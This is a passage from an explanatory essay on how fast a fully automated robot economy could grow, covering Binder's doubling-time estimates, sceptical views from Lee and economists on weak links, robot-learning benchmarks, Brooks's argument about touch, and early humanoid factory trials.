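| Day and night, one-year delay, at most 30% of output invested | 6.7 | more than 10 |

In the essay, Binder therefore expects total output to take several years to double. Electricity would double in about four years and again in another two. With plants running day and night, the model has about 20 million robots by the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Growth starts faster in *AI 2027*, where the special economic zones already make a million robots a month in 2028. After the first few years, Binder's economy grows nearly as fast as the *AI 2027* economy does at first, even though Binder assumes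 that technology never improves.

These figures assume a planner, so they are closer to a best case than a forecast. A real economy would rely largely on investors, who might build robot factories before there was enough electricity to run them. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers, which would temporarily raise the prices of physical goods. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories during the boom.

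Binder also assumes in his model that automated construction works well from the first day. He acknowledges that builders would need time to learn, and that investors might be slow to move their money. But industry may already have shifted towards automation by the time AGI arrives, which would shorten the transition. He leaves both effects out because he has no good way to estimate them.

### Two rougher estimates

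Forethought had reached a similar doubling time a year earlier by two simpler methods. One compares US manufacturers' value added in 2022, $2.6 trillion, with their physical capital, $5.4 trillion. Forethought's page gives both figures in billions, but only trillions make sense. In the official data that Binder uses, private equipment and structures across the US economy are worth about $27 trillion.

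This comparison is a version of the formula for a single industry. Value added per dollar of output is 1 − a, and dividing it by the capital per dollar of output, b, gives the growth rate before wear, (1 − a)/b. Here this is 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year. Forethought's starting figure of about two years would be right if new factories produced nothing until the doubling was complete. If they start producing at once, doubling takes ln 2/0.48 years, or about 17 months. If 8% of the capital also wears out each year, it takes about 21 months.

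Forethought brings its figure down to about a year by allowing for AI management and round-the-clock work, but this allowance is more of a guess than the ratio itself. The ratio also covers only factories. A growing economy needs power stations, which have far more capital relative to their output, and construction firms, which have less.

Forethought also estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. American manual workers earn about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, and did twice as much in each, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a cost of about $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Binder gets six weeks by a similar calculation. He assumes that a robot does $30 worth of work an hour around the clock, or about $260,000 a year, and that mass production brings its cost down to $30,000.

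Robots could not double in number in five months, so Forethought corrects its figure in two ways. A robot's present price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, the cost of each new factory would have to be spread over a single year's robots, and the factory cost per robot would rise tenfold. Doubling in five months would also require building factories within weeks, which would be very expensive, if possible at all. Forethought estimates that these problems would raise the doubling time to between one and two years, and that cheap AI labour might bring it back to about a year or less. It gives this method less weight than the comparison with factory capital.

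A short payback time for robots is better evidence of high demand than of fast growth. If a robot earned back its price in six weeks, every factory owner would want one. But another robot is useful only if it has machines to operate and electricity to run on, and in Binder's model those take up far more of the economy's output than the robots do.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

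Binder's main calculation holds constant the amounts of material and capital that each industry uses per dollar of output. Leontief's record gives some reason to trust this method. In 1945 he projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and was within a couple of percentage points, but growth over those five years was fairly ordinary. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery's share of output is 16 times what it is now, and an expansion that large could cause shortages that never appeared in the 2017 data.

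Advanced computer chips could be a bottleneck. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that chip production is so complex, and its equipment takes so long to make, that extra money might not expand it fast enough. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, and that producers could plan for long waits by expanding earlier. He was sceptical that chips would hold up the transition, but admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that his model might miss the problem because it groups chipmaking with a larger industry.

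Assuming that production methods stay fixed could also make the estimated growth too slow. Producers chose today's methods when labour was expensive and capital was cheap, and a robot economy would reverse that. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that producers can change their methods but not invent new ones. He is most confident about removing things that exist only for human workers, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Removing these and speeding up construction cuts the estimated doubling time to about nine and a half months.

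Producers might also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, because it would be a negligible part of the economy by the end of its life. Older production methods could also help, because they need less capital for each unit of output. American industry has replaced workers with machines since 1947, which has cut the maximum growth rate that its methods would allow with free labour by more than half. If robots made labour cheap, some of the old methods would be worth using again.

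Together, these changes give Binder a central estimate of four to eight months. The evidence for them is uneven. Only 97 of the 398 industries have usable counterparts in the older tables, and engineers have not checked how much more cheaply each kind of machine could be made. Binder expects only a modest gain from better management. In figures he cites, a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more than the average from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between strong and weak factories. Forethought, by contrast, allows for a threefold gain from better-run organisations.

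The tables are also limited because they record dollars, while growth depends on physical goods. A dollar's worth of machinery could be a simple pump or part of a very precise machine tool, and the two are interchangeable in the tables if they come from the same industry. The capital figures are coarser still, covering only about 70 broad industries, so Binder has to give every detailed industry within a group the same ratio of capital to output. This coarseness may not matter much for the overall growth rate. When he used 71 industries throughout, the rate with free labour fell only from 0.61 to 0.57 a year.

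How accountants value old machines may matter more. Binder's capital figures are net of depreciation, so a machine halfway through its life counts for much less than a new one, even if it produces as much. A fast-growing economy would have to buy new machines at full price. If that made capital 50% more expensive in the one-industry example, b would rise from 0.6 to 0.9 and the doubling time from 11 months to about 17. New machines would need replacing less often at first, which would offset part of the increase.

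The cost of robot labour is also uncertain. In the essay, Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but his own technical tables show a larger effect. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with plants used as they are now, the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1 if robots cost ten times as much and AI needs ten times as much computing power. Growth would still be very fast by historical standards, but substantially slower.

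The estimate for computing power could be wrong by more than a factor of ten. Binder assumes that one server, which costs about $425,000 including its share of a data centre, could replace about 130 workers, or roughly $3,300 per worker. He bases this on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If the true requirement were 100 times his central figure, each worker would need about $330,000 of computing equipment, nearly five times the $70,000 that Binder counts as a worker's annual cost. He accepts that very inefficient AI could slow growth a great deal, but expects costs to fall quickly, as they have for tasks that AI can already perform.

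A doubling time of two to three years is easier to defend than one year because it allows for consumption, construction delays and uncertain costs. That would still be about ten times faster than the world economy grows now. But the calculation assumes full automation without giving a reason to expect it. Vasco Grilo made this criticism when he reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Grilo thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees. He thinks economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that AI will not automate the whole economy, and he concedes that they may be right.

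## The view that automating physical work will take decades

Binder's doubling times apply only once machines can run the whole economy, which sceptics think is decades away. Many of them accept that AI may soon do most cognitive work, but they expect physical machines to spread slowly and the last few jobs that only people can do to hold back the rest of the economy.

### Self-sufficient AI

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate between Cotra, the METR researcher, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about self-driving cars and delivery robots. They disagreed about when AI could sustain itself without people. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep increasing its numbers with no physical or mental work from people. If a plague killed everyone, self-sufficient AI would repair whatever broke, keep the power stations running and mine quartz to make silicon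 for new chips.

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10–20%.

Lee's main evidence is how slowly earlier machines have spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that such robots seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots are still far from common. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but because the hardware needed no major breakthrough, he suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profit margins slowed the company down.

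Repairs could be a bigger problem for humanoid robots. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out. Binder values a robot's work at $30 an hour, or about $5,000 for a week of nonstop work. The robot in Lee's example could still pay for itself if each repair cost a few hundred dollars, but not if it cost $5,000. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid with all of a person's physical abilities to 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair. Until then, he expects companies to prefer simpler machines bolted to the floor, which can do 90% of a job if a person puts a box of parts next to them.

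Cotra replies that poor control probably limits robots more than poor bodies do, as it did with self-driving cars. Manufacturers already make thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of humanoid robots a year, so better AI would have bodies to control as soon as it arrived. Lee doubts that today's robot bodies, especially their hands, are good enough. He agrees that output and cost are predictable once mass production starts, but does not agree that anyone can predict when a machine will become reliable.

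Even very good robots might leave people with the last 1% of the work, and Lee pointed out that this work is spread all over the world. If a chip plant needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do what the robots can't. Other people have to climb telephone poles or pull cables through crawl spaces. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of robots. Lee thought it would take far more people, probably tens of millions.

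Lee also worries about know-how that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra expects AI companies to train their systems on this work because the demand for chips makes it valuable, and she expects AI to get better at learning by trial and error. Lee agrees that more chip plants would be profitable, but suspects that the main obstacle is passing on expertise, not a shortage of labor. If so, automation could help more than he allows, because a company could copy an AI that had learned the job to every new plant instead of training each new worker separately.

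Lee's forecast is about self-sufficiency, which requires machines to do without people entirely. It is less of an obstacle to a robot economy, which can use a small amount of human labour. Lee himself thinks AI could run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything, although he hopes people would refuse. This is close to Forethought's stage of AI-directed human labour. If the last 1% of the work took 30 million people, that would be about 1% of the world's workers.

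Lee and Cotra both named evidence that would change their minds. Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if companies began making cheap, reliable humanoid robots in fast-growing numbers, even if the robots had poor hands. Cotra would move her dates later if general-purpose robotics made no progress in the next couple of years. She also wants someone to count the people the AI supply chain depends on, which she guesses is now tens of millions.

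### Waymo's slow expansion

The robotaxi company Waymo is the best current example of how long a working machine can take to spread. According to Lee, its software already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago. Reaching 99.99% meant making a hundred times fewer mistakes, and nobody could predict how long that would take.

By November 2026, Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company calculates that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so older miles may be weak evidence of how safe the present system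 is.

Despite this record, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Six days earlier, three had driven into a closed construction zone. Another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country. It had already paused them in May after similar incidents, but its corrections had not solved the problem. Even before the November ban, it offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

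Waymo's experience supports Lee on two points. Rare situations such as roadworks can remain a problem long after a machine outperforms people on average. Regulators may also restrict a machine because of those rare failures, even if its overall record is good. Reimer thinks that to expand, robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. Robotaxis also still depend on remote staff, who help when a car gets into difficulty.

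Factories are easier to automate than freeway driving because a robot that gets stuck behind a fence can usually stop and wait for help, while a taxi that stops on a freeway puts people in danger. Waymo also built its system without AGI. Binder expects AGI workers, particularly in software, to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, because they could take up existing jobs. But someone still has to build, deliver and repair robots, so Waymo's experience remains a useful warning that automating physical work can be slow.

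### The pace of people and organisations

Regulation is only one way institutions slow technology down. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of progress will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But even if AI discovered a drug in days, for example, patients would still wait years for clinical trials.

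Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such delays as permanent. For instance, they ask whether simulations could replace some drug tests, and they criticise people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They give no date for automating physical work, so their argument supports slow change in general more than it supports Lee's 50 years. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote in their first tests. If the gap persists, it would matter for a robot economy, because opening a mine or starting a factory is more like an open-ended task than a mathematical proof.

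Office work already shows how organisations can fail to benefit from a new ability. In *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026), executives report that teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, but that their companies as a whole have not, because the teams cause infighting and coordination problems. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), executives say that most companies have bought AI tools without working out what to do next. These are anecdotes, but they come from many kinds of companies and from the work that AI does best.

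Binder accepts that adoption will take time but thinks this could only delay an industrial explosion. He calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, and notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. New companies could also avoid much of the trouble Mollick describes by organising themselves around AI from the start.

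Adoption may take much longer than a few years. Edison began experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, and electricity took about 50 years to transform factories and cities, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), an account of an article by the economist Charles Jones. AI that could plan new factories should shorten that delay, but each factory would still need land, a power connection and permission to build.

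### Weak links

Economists have a separate reason to expect slow growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) explains that they take bottlenecks in production much more seriously than AI researchers do. Economists call these bottlenecks weak links, because the weakest part of a production process limits the output of the whole. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives computing as an example. A person with a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

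Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Their key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, producers need every task in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels. If σ is one or more, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3, which makes tasks strong complements.

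For two equally important tasks, total output is

Y = [½a^((σ−1)/σ) + ½b^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here a is the output of the task machines do, b is the output of the task people do, and both start at 1. Suppose machines keep improving while b stays at 1. With σ = 0.3, the results are as follows.

| Output of the machines' task | Total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.34 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 |

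Doubling the machines' output raises the total by 25%, but no further improvement in the machines could add more than another ten percentage points. In general, if machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 1%. Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited automation of all cognitive labour, which they take to be a third of the economy. The formula gives an output gain of about 19%.

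These small gains depend heavily on σ. If σ were 0.75, automating cognitive labour would more than triple output. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* and note that published estimates fall both below and above one.

### When freed workers can remove the bottleneck

The formula above also assumes that output from the human tasks stays the same. Binder instead assumes that workers freed by automation move to the remaining human tasks, which is how he gets his 20-fold growth when one task in 20 still needs humans.

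Suppose 100 workers are divided equally among 20 tasks, and producers need all the tasks in fixed proportions. Machines then take over 19 of them. If the five people on the last task get no help, total output can't rise. If the other 95 join them, the last task can expand 20-fold, and so can total output. How far output can grow depends on how many of the freed workers can move to the last task.

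| Freed workers who can do the last task | Possible rise in output |
|---|---|
| None | none |
| 10% | 2.9-fold |
| 50% | 10.5-fold |
| All | 20-fold |

Binder is therefore right if most people could learn the last jobs still done by humans, such as carrying boxes of parts. The economists' result is a better guide if those jobs require rare skills or take place where few people live. A shortage of night-shift experts on one machine in a Taiwanese chip plant would limit production much more than a shortage of porters. Detailed instructions from AI could let more people do skilled jobs, but they can't bring workers to remote sites such as a mine in Chile.

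Repairs may be less of a limit than Lee fears. If the weekly breakdown he describes takes a technician a full day to fix, five robots need one full-time technician. Five robots running day and night work as many hours as about 20 people, so people would still do roughly one job in 20. With enough technicians, even robots this unreliable would allow something close to Binder's 20-fold expansion.

The expansion would stop after twenty-fold growth, however, because no spare workers would be left. That is a little over four doublings, which would take about four years at Binder's rate of one a year, or 9 to 13 years at two to three years each. Jones and Tonetti find that if 5% of tasks could never be automated, growth would finally slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5% a year. Binder expects AI to have automated the last tasks long before then. That is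 plausible, but it is a forecast about technology, and the rest of the argument does not depend on one.

### Modest and explosive forecasts

Growth forecasts differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how much work will still need people, and for how long. The table converts several of these forecasts to doubling times. Sytsma is an economist at the research organisation RAND. AI agents are AI systems that work on their own.

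| Forecast | Growth per year | Doubling time | Work that still needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sytsma, AI as a tool, average for 2025–2045 | 2.0% | 35 years | All of it |
| Jones and Tonetti, automation continues as in the past, 2075 | 2.5% | 28 years | A slowly shrinking share |
| Sytsma, AI agents, average for 2025–2045 | 5.8% | 12 years | None |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines improve as fast as computers, 2040 | 9.6% | 7.6 years | A quickly shrinking share |
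| Korinek and colleagues, extreme case, 2030 | 15% | 5 years | Physical work and over half of cognitive work |
| Binder, full automation | about 100% | 1 year | None |

Some economists expect even less than the first row. One well-known estimate is that AI would add only about 1% to US output over a decade. Binder criticises it for in effect assuming that AI would stay at its 2023 abilities. Electricity, antibiotics and computers did not lift US growth per person above roughly 2% a year for long, which supports the economists' view. But those inventions left most jobs to people, so they are weak evidence about machines that could do every job.

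In Jones and Tonetti's faster case, incomes would become infinite before 2060 if machines eventually took over every task, but not if people always had to do a few of them. The two economists therefore agree with Binder that full automation would bring explosive growth, but disagree about whether and when full automation will happen. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), by Bayesian Investor, a blogger who had heard Jones speak, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones expects.

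Korinek and colleagues model rapid growth without any robots. In their extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and output is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. This is more than the 19% above partly because they use a higher σ and allow displaced workers to find other jobs. They leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why their scenarios stop at 2030.

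RAND's result is unusual in combining full automation with fairly modest growth. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares 1,000 simulations of an economy in which AI agents can fully replace people with an economy in which AI only assists them. Growth was on average 3.8 percentage points a year faster with agents. A few simulations with explosive growth raise that average, and the median difference was 2.6 points.

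RAND's economy of agents has no weak links left, so something else must keep growth down. One explanation is the cost of AI workers. In Sytsma's simulations, the number of agents that a given amount of computing power can support varies by a factor of 1,000, and this affects the result more than anything else. The share of output that goes into computing, which ranges from 0.3% to 10%, also has a large effect. When agents are cheap and investment is high, output in 2045 is sometimes several orders of magnitude larger than it would be with AI as a tool. Binder assumes that AI labour is much cheaper than in most of these simulations and that the economy reinvests at least half of its output, compared with total savings of 20–30% in RAND's model.

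The forecasts are also for different things. Most economists forecast gross domestic product (GDP), which counts goods and services at their prices, while Binder forecasts the physical quantity of goods. If robots made steel and machines almost free, people would spend a larger share of their money on services that still needed human workers, and GDP could grow slowly while factories multiplied. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some work for decades, such as running a kindergarten, playing professional sport and caring for a confused patient at night. Robots can be made without any of these, but not without the mines, cables and chip plants that Lee describes, so his examples are a more serious challenge to a robot economy than most of theirs.

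## Whether robots can do the work

Mining ore, laying cable and running a chip plant all involve handling objects, and robots are still much worse at that than people. Researchers disagree about whether the main cause is the robots' control software or their bodies. The answer affects how soon a robot economy could start, because better software could reach every existing robot within days, while better hands would have to be designed, tested and built.

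Letting a person control the robot is one way to separate the two explanations. If the person can do a job with the machine and the AI can't, the body is good enough for that job. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison on three types of two-armed robot, using 18 tasks such as plugging in a charger, hanging up mugs and packing a backpack. Each AI had ten attempts at every task, and three judges scored each attempt double-blind. The best of the ten AI models completed 12.8% of its attempts. Skilled operators, who moved a matching pair of arms for the robot to copy, completed all of theirs.

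So control is the problem for tasks like these. But the AI models learned each task from 100 human demonstrations, so the researchers could hardly have included a task that people couldn't do with those arms. The demonstrations also averaged 36 seconds, far too short to show how the arms would hold up in a factory.

### How robots learn

Most current robot models are vision-language-action models. Developers make them by further training an AI that already understands pictures and text to produce movements. The model receives camera images, an instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and returns a short sequence of movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works in the field and describes where the training data comes from.

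The basic source of training data is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the images and movements. In imitation learning, a model then learns to predict what the person did. The company Physical Intelligence trained its 2024 model π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, and the 2026 model LingBot-VLA was trained on about 20,000 hours. A well-known weakness of imitation is that small errors add up until the robot is in a position that no demonstration covered and has not learned how to recover.

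Reinforcement learning helps with this because the robot practises by itself and is trained to favour actions that turn out better than expected. Physical Intelligence used it to train robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, it more than doubled the amount the robots got done in the same time and cut their failure rate by about half.

Developers also use simulations, where a robot can make millions of attempts cheaply. Simulated contact and friction never exactly match reality, but skills learned in simulation can still transfer to real robots. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a small language model that learned in simulation to write code for stacking cubes. It succeeded 44% of the time in simulation and 76% of the time on a real arm, with no further training. The code called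 ready-made functions instead of working from raw camera images, so the different appearance of the real scene hardly mattered.

Robots still have far less training data than language models do. The roboticist Ken Goldberg put the gap at 100,000 years of data in an interview with The Robot Report. LingBot-VLA's 20,000 hours amount to a little over two years. A fleet of 100,000 robots working day and night would record 100,000 years of experience in one year, though much would be repetitive. Nobody will buy such a fleet for ordinary work until the robots are useful, so companies have to pay for much of the early data themselves. The humanoid maker Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores, according to *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026).

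### Language models as planners

A language model can break a job such as cleaning a kitchen into steps and pass each step to a robot model, which works out the movements. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested how much this division of labour matters. When language models had to direct every movement of a simulated arm, even the best completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks. They did far better when they supervised a robot model. The robot model did slightly better without a supervisor on most tasks, but the strongest language models helped with tasks it could not do alone.

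Language models are also slow to react. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, and the language models could issue at most 0.4 a second. Berman and colleagues had to pause the simulation while the models generated each command. A fixed arm can wait for its next instruction without falling over, so slow reactions matter less in much factory work.

The leading systems improved quickly in the months after these tests appeared in July. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, placed two language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, above every specialised robot model in November. The two language models control robots by writing code. Playground also tracks the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system can complete at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August,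 then to 43% in the next three months.

Robots are still slow and expensive to run. On the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the top language model finishes one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and uses about $115 of computing. Binder assumes a worker costs $30 an hour, so $115 would pay a person for nearly four hours.

Playground calculates that if progress continued for another year at the pace since September, the top system would finish about nine in ten of these tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. The faster projection is uncertain because it extends three months of progress over a whole year. Since $12 would pay a person for 24 minutes, the system would still be too expensive for most three-minute jobs unless computing also became cheaper. Playground's estimate doesn't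 include cheaper computing, only the savings from fewer failures.

Language models may save more money at first by doing the engineering. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, completed a set of robot-dog tasks about 20 times faster than the fastest human team had less than a year earlier. The model still struggled to make the dog move a beach ball precisely.

### Practised tasks and unfamiliar places

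Robots do much better at tasks they have practised. In *RxBrain* (2026), a robot model set a table correctly in 97 of 100 attempts and put away glasses in 95, but picked up trash in only 68. Even 97% is low for a factory. A robot that handled one part a minute around the clock at that rate would fail about 43 times a day, and somebody would have to deal with each failure.

Changes that a person would barely notice can ruin a robot's performance. In the simulated half of RoboDojo, the model with the highest overall score in July scored 22 out of 100 on one group of tasks in the standard scene, but only 1.6 when Chen and colleagues changed the background, lighting, clutter and objects. *HEIR* (2026) reports that freely available robot models failed so badly in natural household scenes that testing them was uninformative. After extra training on the project's own data, the best of three models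 completed 68% of its attempts at 20 pick-and-place tasks.

Figure has published one of the better results for robots in unfamiliar places. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the company's Helix 2.5 model completed whole chores, such as making a bed or tidying a living room, in 56% of trials across 30 homes that were new to it. A version without Figure's data on human behaviour completed them in 9%. The figures come from the company, but such a large difference suggests that more varied data helps a great deal.

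| Source | Task and setting | Success |
|---|---|---|
| *RxBrain* | Setting a table, practised | 97% |
| *HEIR* | Household pick-and-place, after extra training | 68% |
| Salvador | Whole chores in unfamiliar homes | 56% |
| Chen and colleagues | 18 difficult tasks, practised, best AI in July | 13% |
| Chen and colleagues | The same 18 tasks, human operators | 100% |

The table can't be used to rank the models because the tasks differ too much. Results also go out of date quickly. In July, the best model completed 8.8% of RoboDojo's simulated tasks, compared with 76% for human operators. By the start of December, the best model result had risen to 36%, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026), a Chinese news report.

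Some models can also take on new jobs with little preparation. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Physical Intelligence that folded a T-shirt using a robot for which it had no laundry data. It did as well as expert operators did on their first attempts with the same robot. A person also talked the model step by step through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Developers can use such a session to train the model to do the job alone.

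### Brooks's argument about touch

In the best-known case against humanoid robots, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that companies are training robots on the wrong data, because videos of hands at work don't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. They detect pressure, stretching and the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

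Brooks accepts that learning from huge amounts of data has worked for speech, images and text. But in those fields, engineers had already found ways to record and transmit the information a person needs. Telephone companies, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener must hear to understand speech. Nobody has developed anything similar for touch, so Brooks thinks AI companies have no suitable data to collect, however much they spend. In September 2025 he wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had called this "a few-years-away problem", Scientific American reports. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips for robots and Brooks's company makes wheeled robots for warehouses.

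Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took four times as long, which shows how much people rely on touch. Even so, she lit the match, and a robot that took four times as long as a person could match a full-time worker's weekly output by working around the clock. But the woman could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and most robots have very little of this sensing.

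### Simple hands and redesigned workplaces

People can do a lot with crude hands. Binder notes that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses. These have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch, though the wearer can feel some of the force through the cable. The operators in RoboDojo also did precise tasks, such as pushing tubes into narrow holes, using robots with cameras on the head and wrists. Chen and colleagues mention no touch sensors on these robots.

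This is good evidence that a robot doesn't need a humanlike hand for many jobs, but weaker evidence against Brooks's main claim, which is about learning. The operators had handled objects all their lives and knew how a tube behaves when it jams. An AI that has only watched videos might never learn this. The best evidence that it can is recent progress on precision tasks. Playground found no measurable improvement in the year to August 2026, but over the next three months the leading system's odds of beating a given rival rose 21-fold. Robots might also make up for poor touch with other sensors, as some self-driving cars use lasers and radar because their cameras see less well than human eyes.

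Factories can also change the work to suit the machine. A person needs fingers to hold a drill and pull its trigger, but an engineer can bolt the drill to a robot arm and switch it on electronically. Brooks gives a similar example from warehouses, where shippers adopted soft packages partly because suction cups can grip them easily. The work is harder to redesign when it involves repairs, old buildings or cables in crawl spaces, because the robot has to deal with whatever is there.

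Durability is a separate problem that better control and touch would not solve. Brooks writes that no one has made jointed fingers strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. Simple grippers avoid that problem, but a walking robot still has many motors that can wear out, like the elbow motor in Lee's example. A prototype might also run for only an hour or two on a battery.

### Humanoids in factories now

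Humanoid robots have begun to do real factory work, mostly in trials. Eight robots from the Chinese company Agibot worked around the clock on a tablet-computer production line from 23 to 28 June 2026, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). They loaded, unloaded and moved parts to within a millimetre, and the company says they told good products from faulty ones every time. The article gives no figures for cost, breakdowns or how often people had to step in. The first workstation took about four months to set up, but later ones took one or two weeks.

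Loading and unloading are among the easier factory jobs, and a simpler machine can often do them. Agibot says the main obstacle to wider use is finding jobs in which the robots make commercial sense, not making enough robots. A trade-press article, *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li 2026), similarly concludes that mass production is running ahead of proven demand, and that makers now have to show that their robots are reliable and cheap enough.

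Robots without a human shape may be further along. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes an autonomous wheel loader that fills dump trucks for a paying customer in Utah with no operator inside. After four days of work on the AI model, a two-armed robot made by another customer, Almond, could smooth the rough edges of spacers used in its own assembly. This is only a small step in making a robot, but a robot economy would need robots to do this kind of work.

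Walking robots can also injure people if they fall, so Brooks advises staying at least three metres away from a full-size one. Keeping that distance would undo much of the benefit of a machine that fits into human workplaces, though the danger would matter less in a factory with no people.

### What would settle the dispute

A convincing test would use ordinary factory jobs that the robot's makers had not seen in advance. The makers would get a few days to teach the robot each job, and it would then work for months while outsiders counted every good part, failure, repair and hour of human help. Skilled operators could do the same jobs by remote control with identical robots. If the operators succeeded where the AI failed, the problem would be the AI's control of the robot, but if both failed because fingers broke or motors wore out, the problem would be the hardware.

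The test has to last months because a robot could take that long to earn back its cost. Binder's six-week payback time assumes that the robot works as fast as a person. At a quarter of that speed, it would take more than five months to earn back its cost, and longer once electricity, computing, repairs and supervision are included. Agibot's robots worked for at most 144 hours in their June trial.

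## How fast robot production could rise

A robot that passed such a test would probably attract far more orders than its makers could fill. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how long manufacturers would take to catch up. It assumes that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so demand is enormous and money doesn't limit production.

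They also assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole expansion, and they mostly leave out the help robots could give in building more robots. Their figures are therefore an estimate of what people could achieve, and superintelligence might do better.

### Output in 2025

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
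| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

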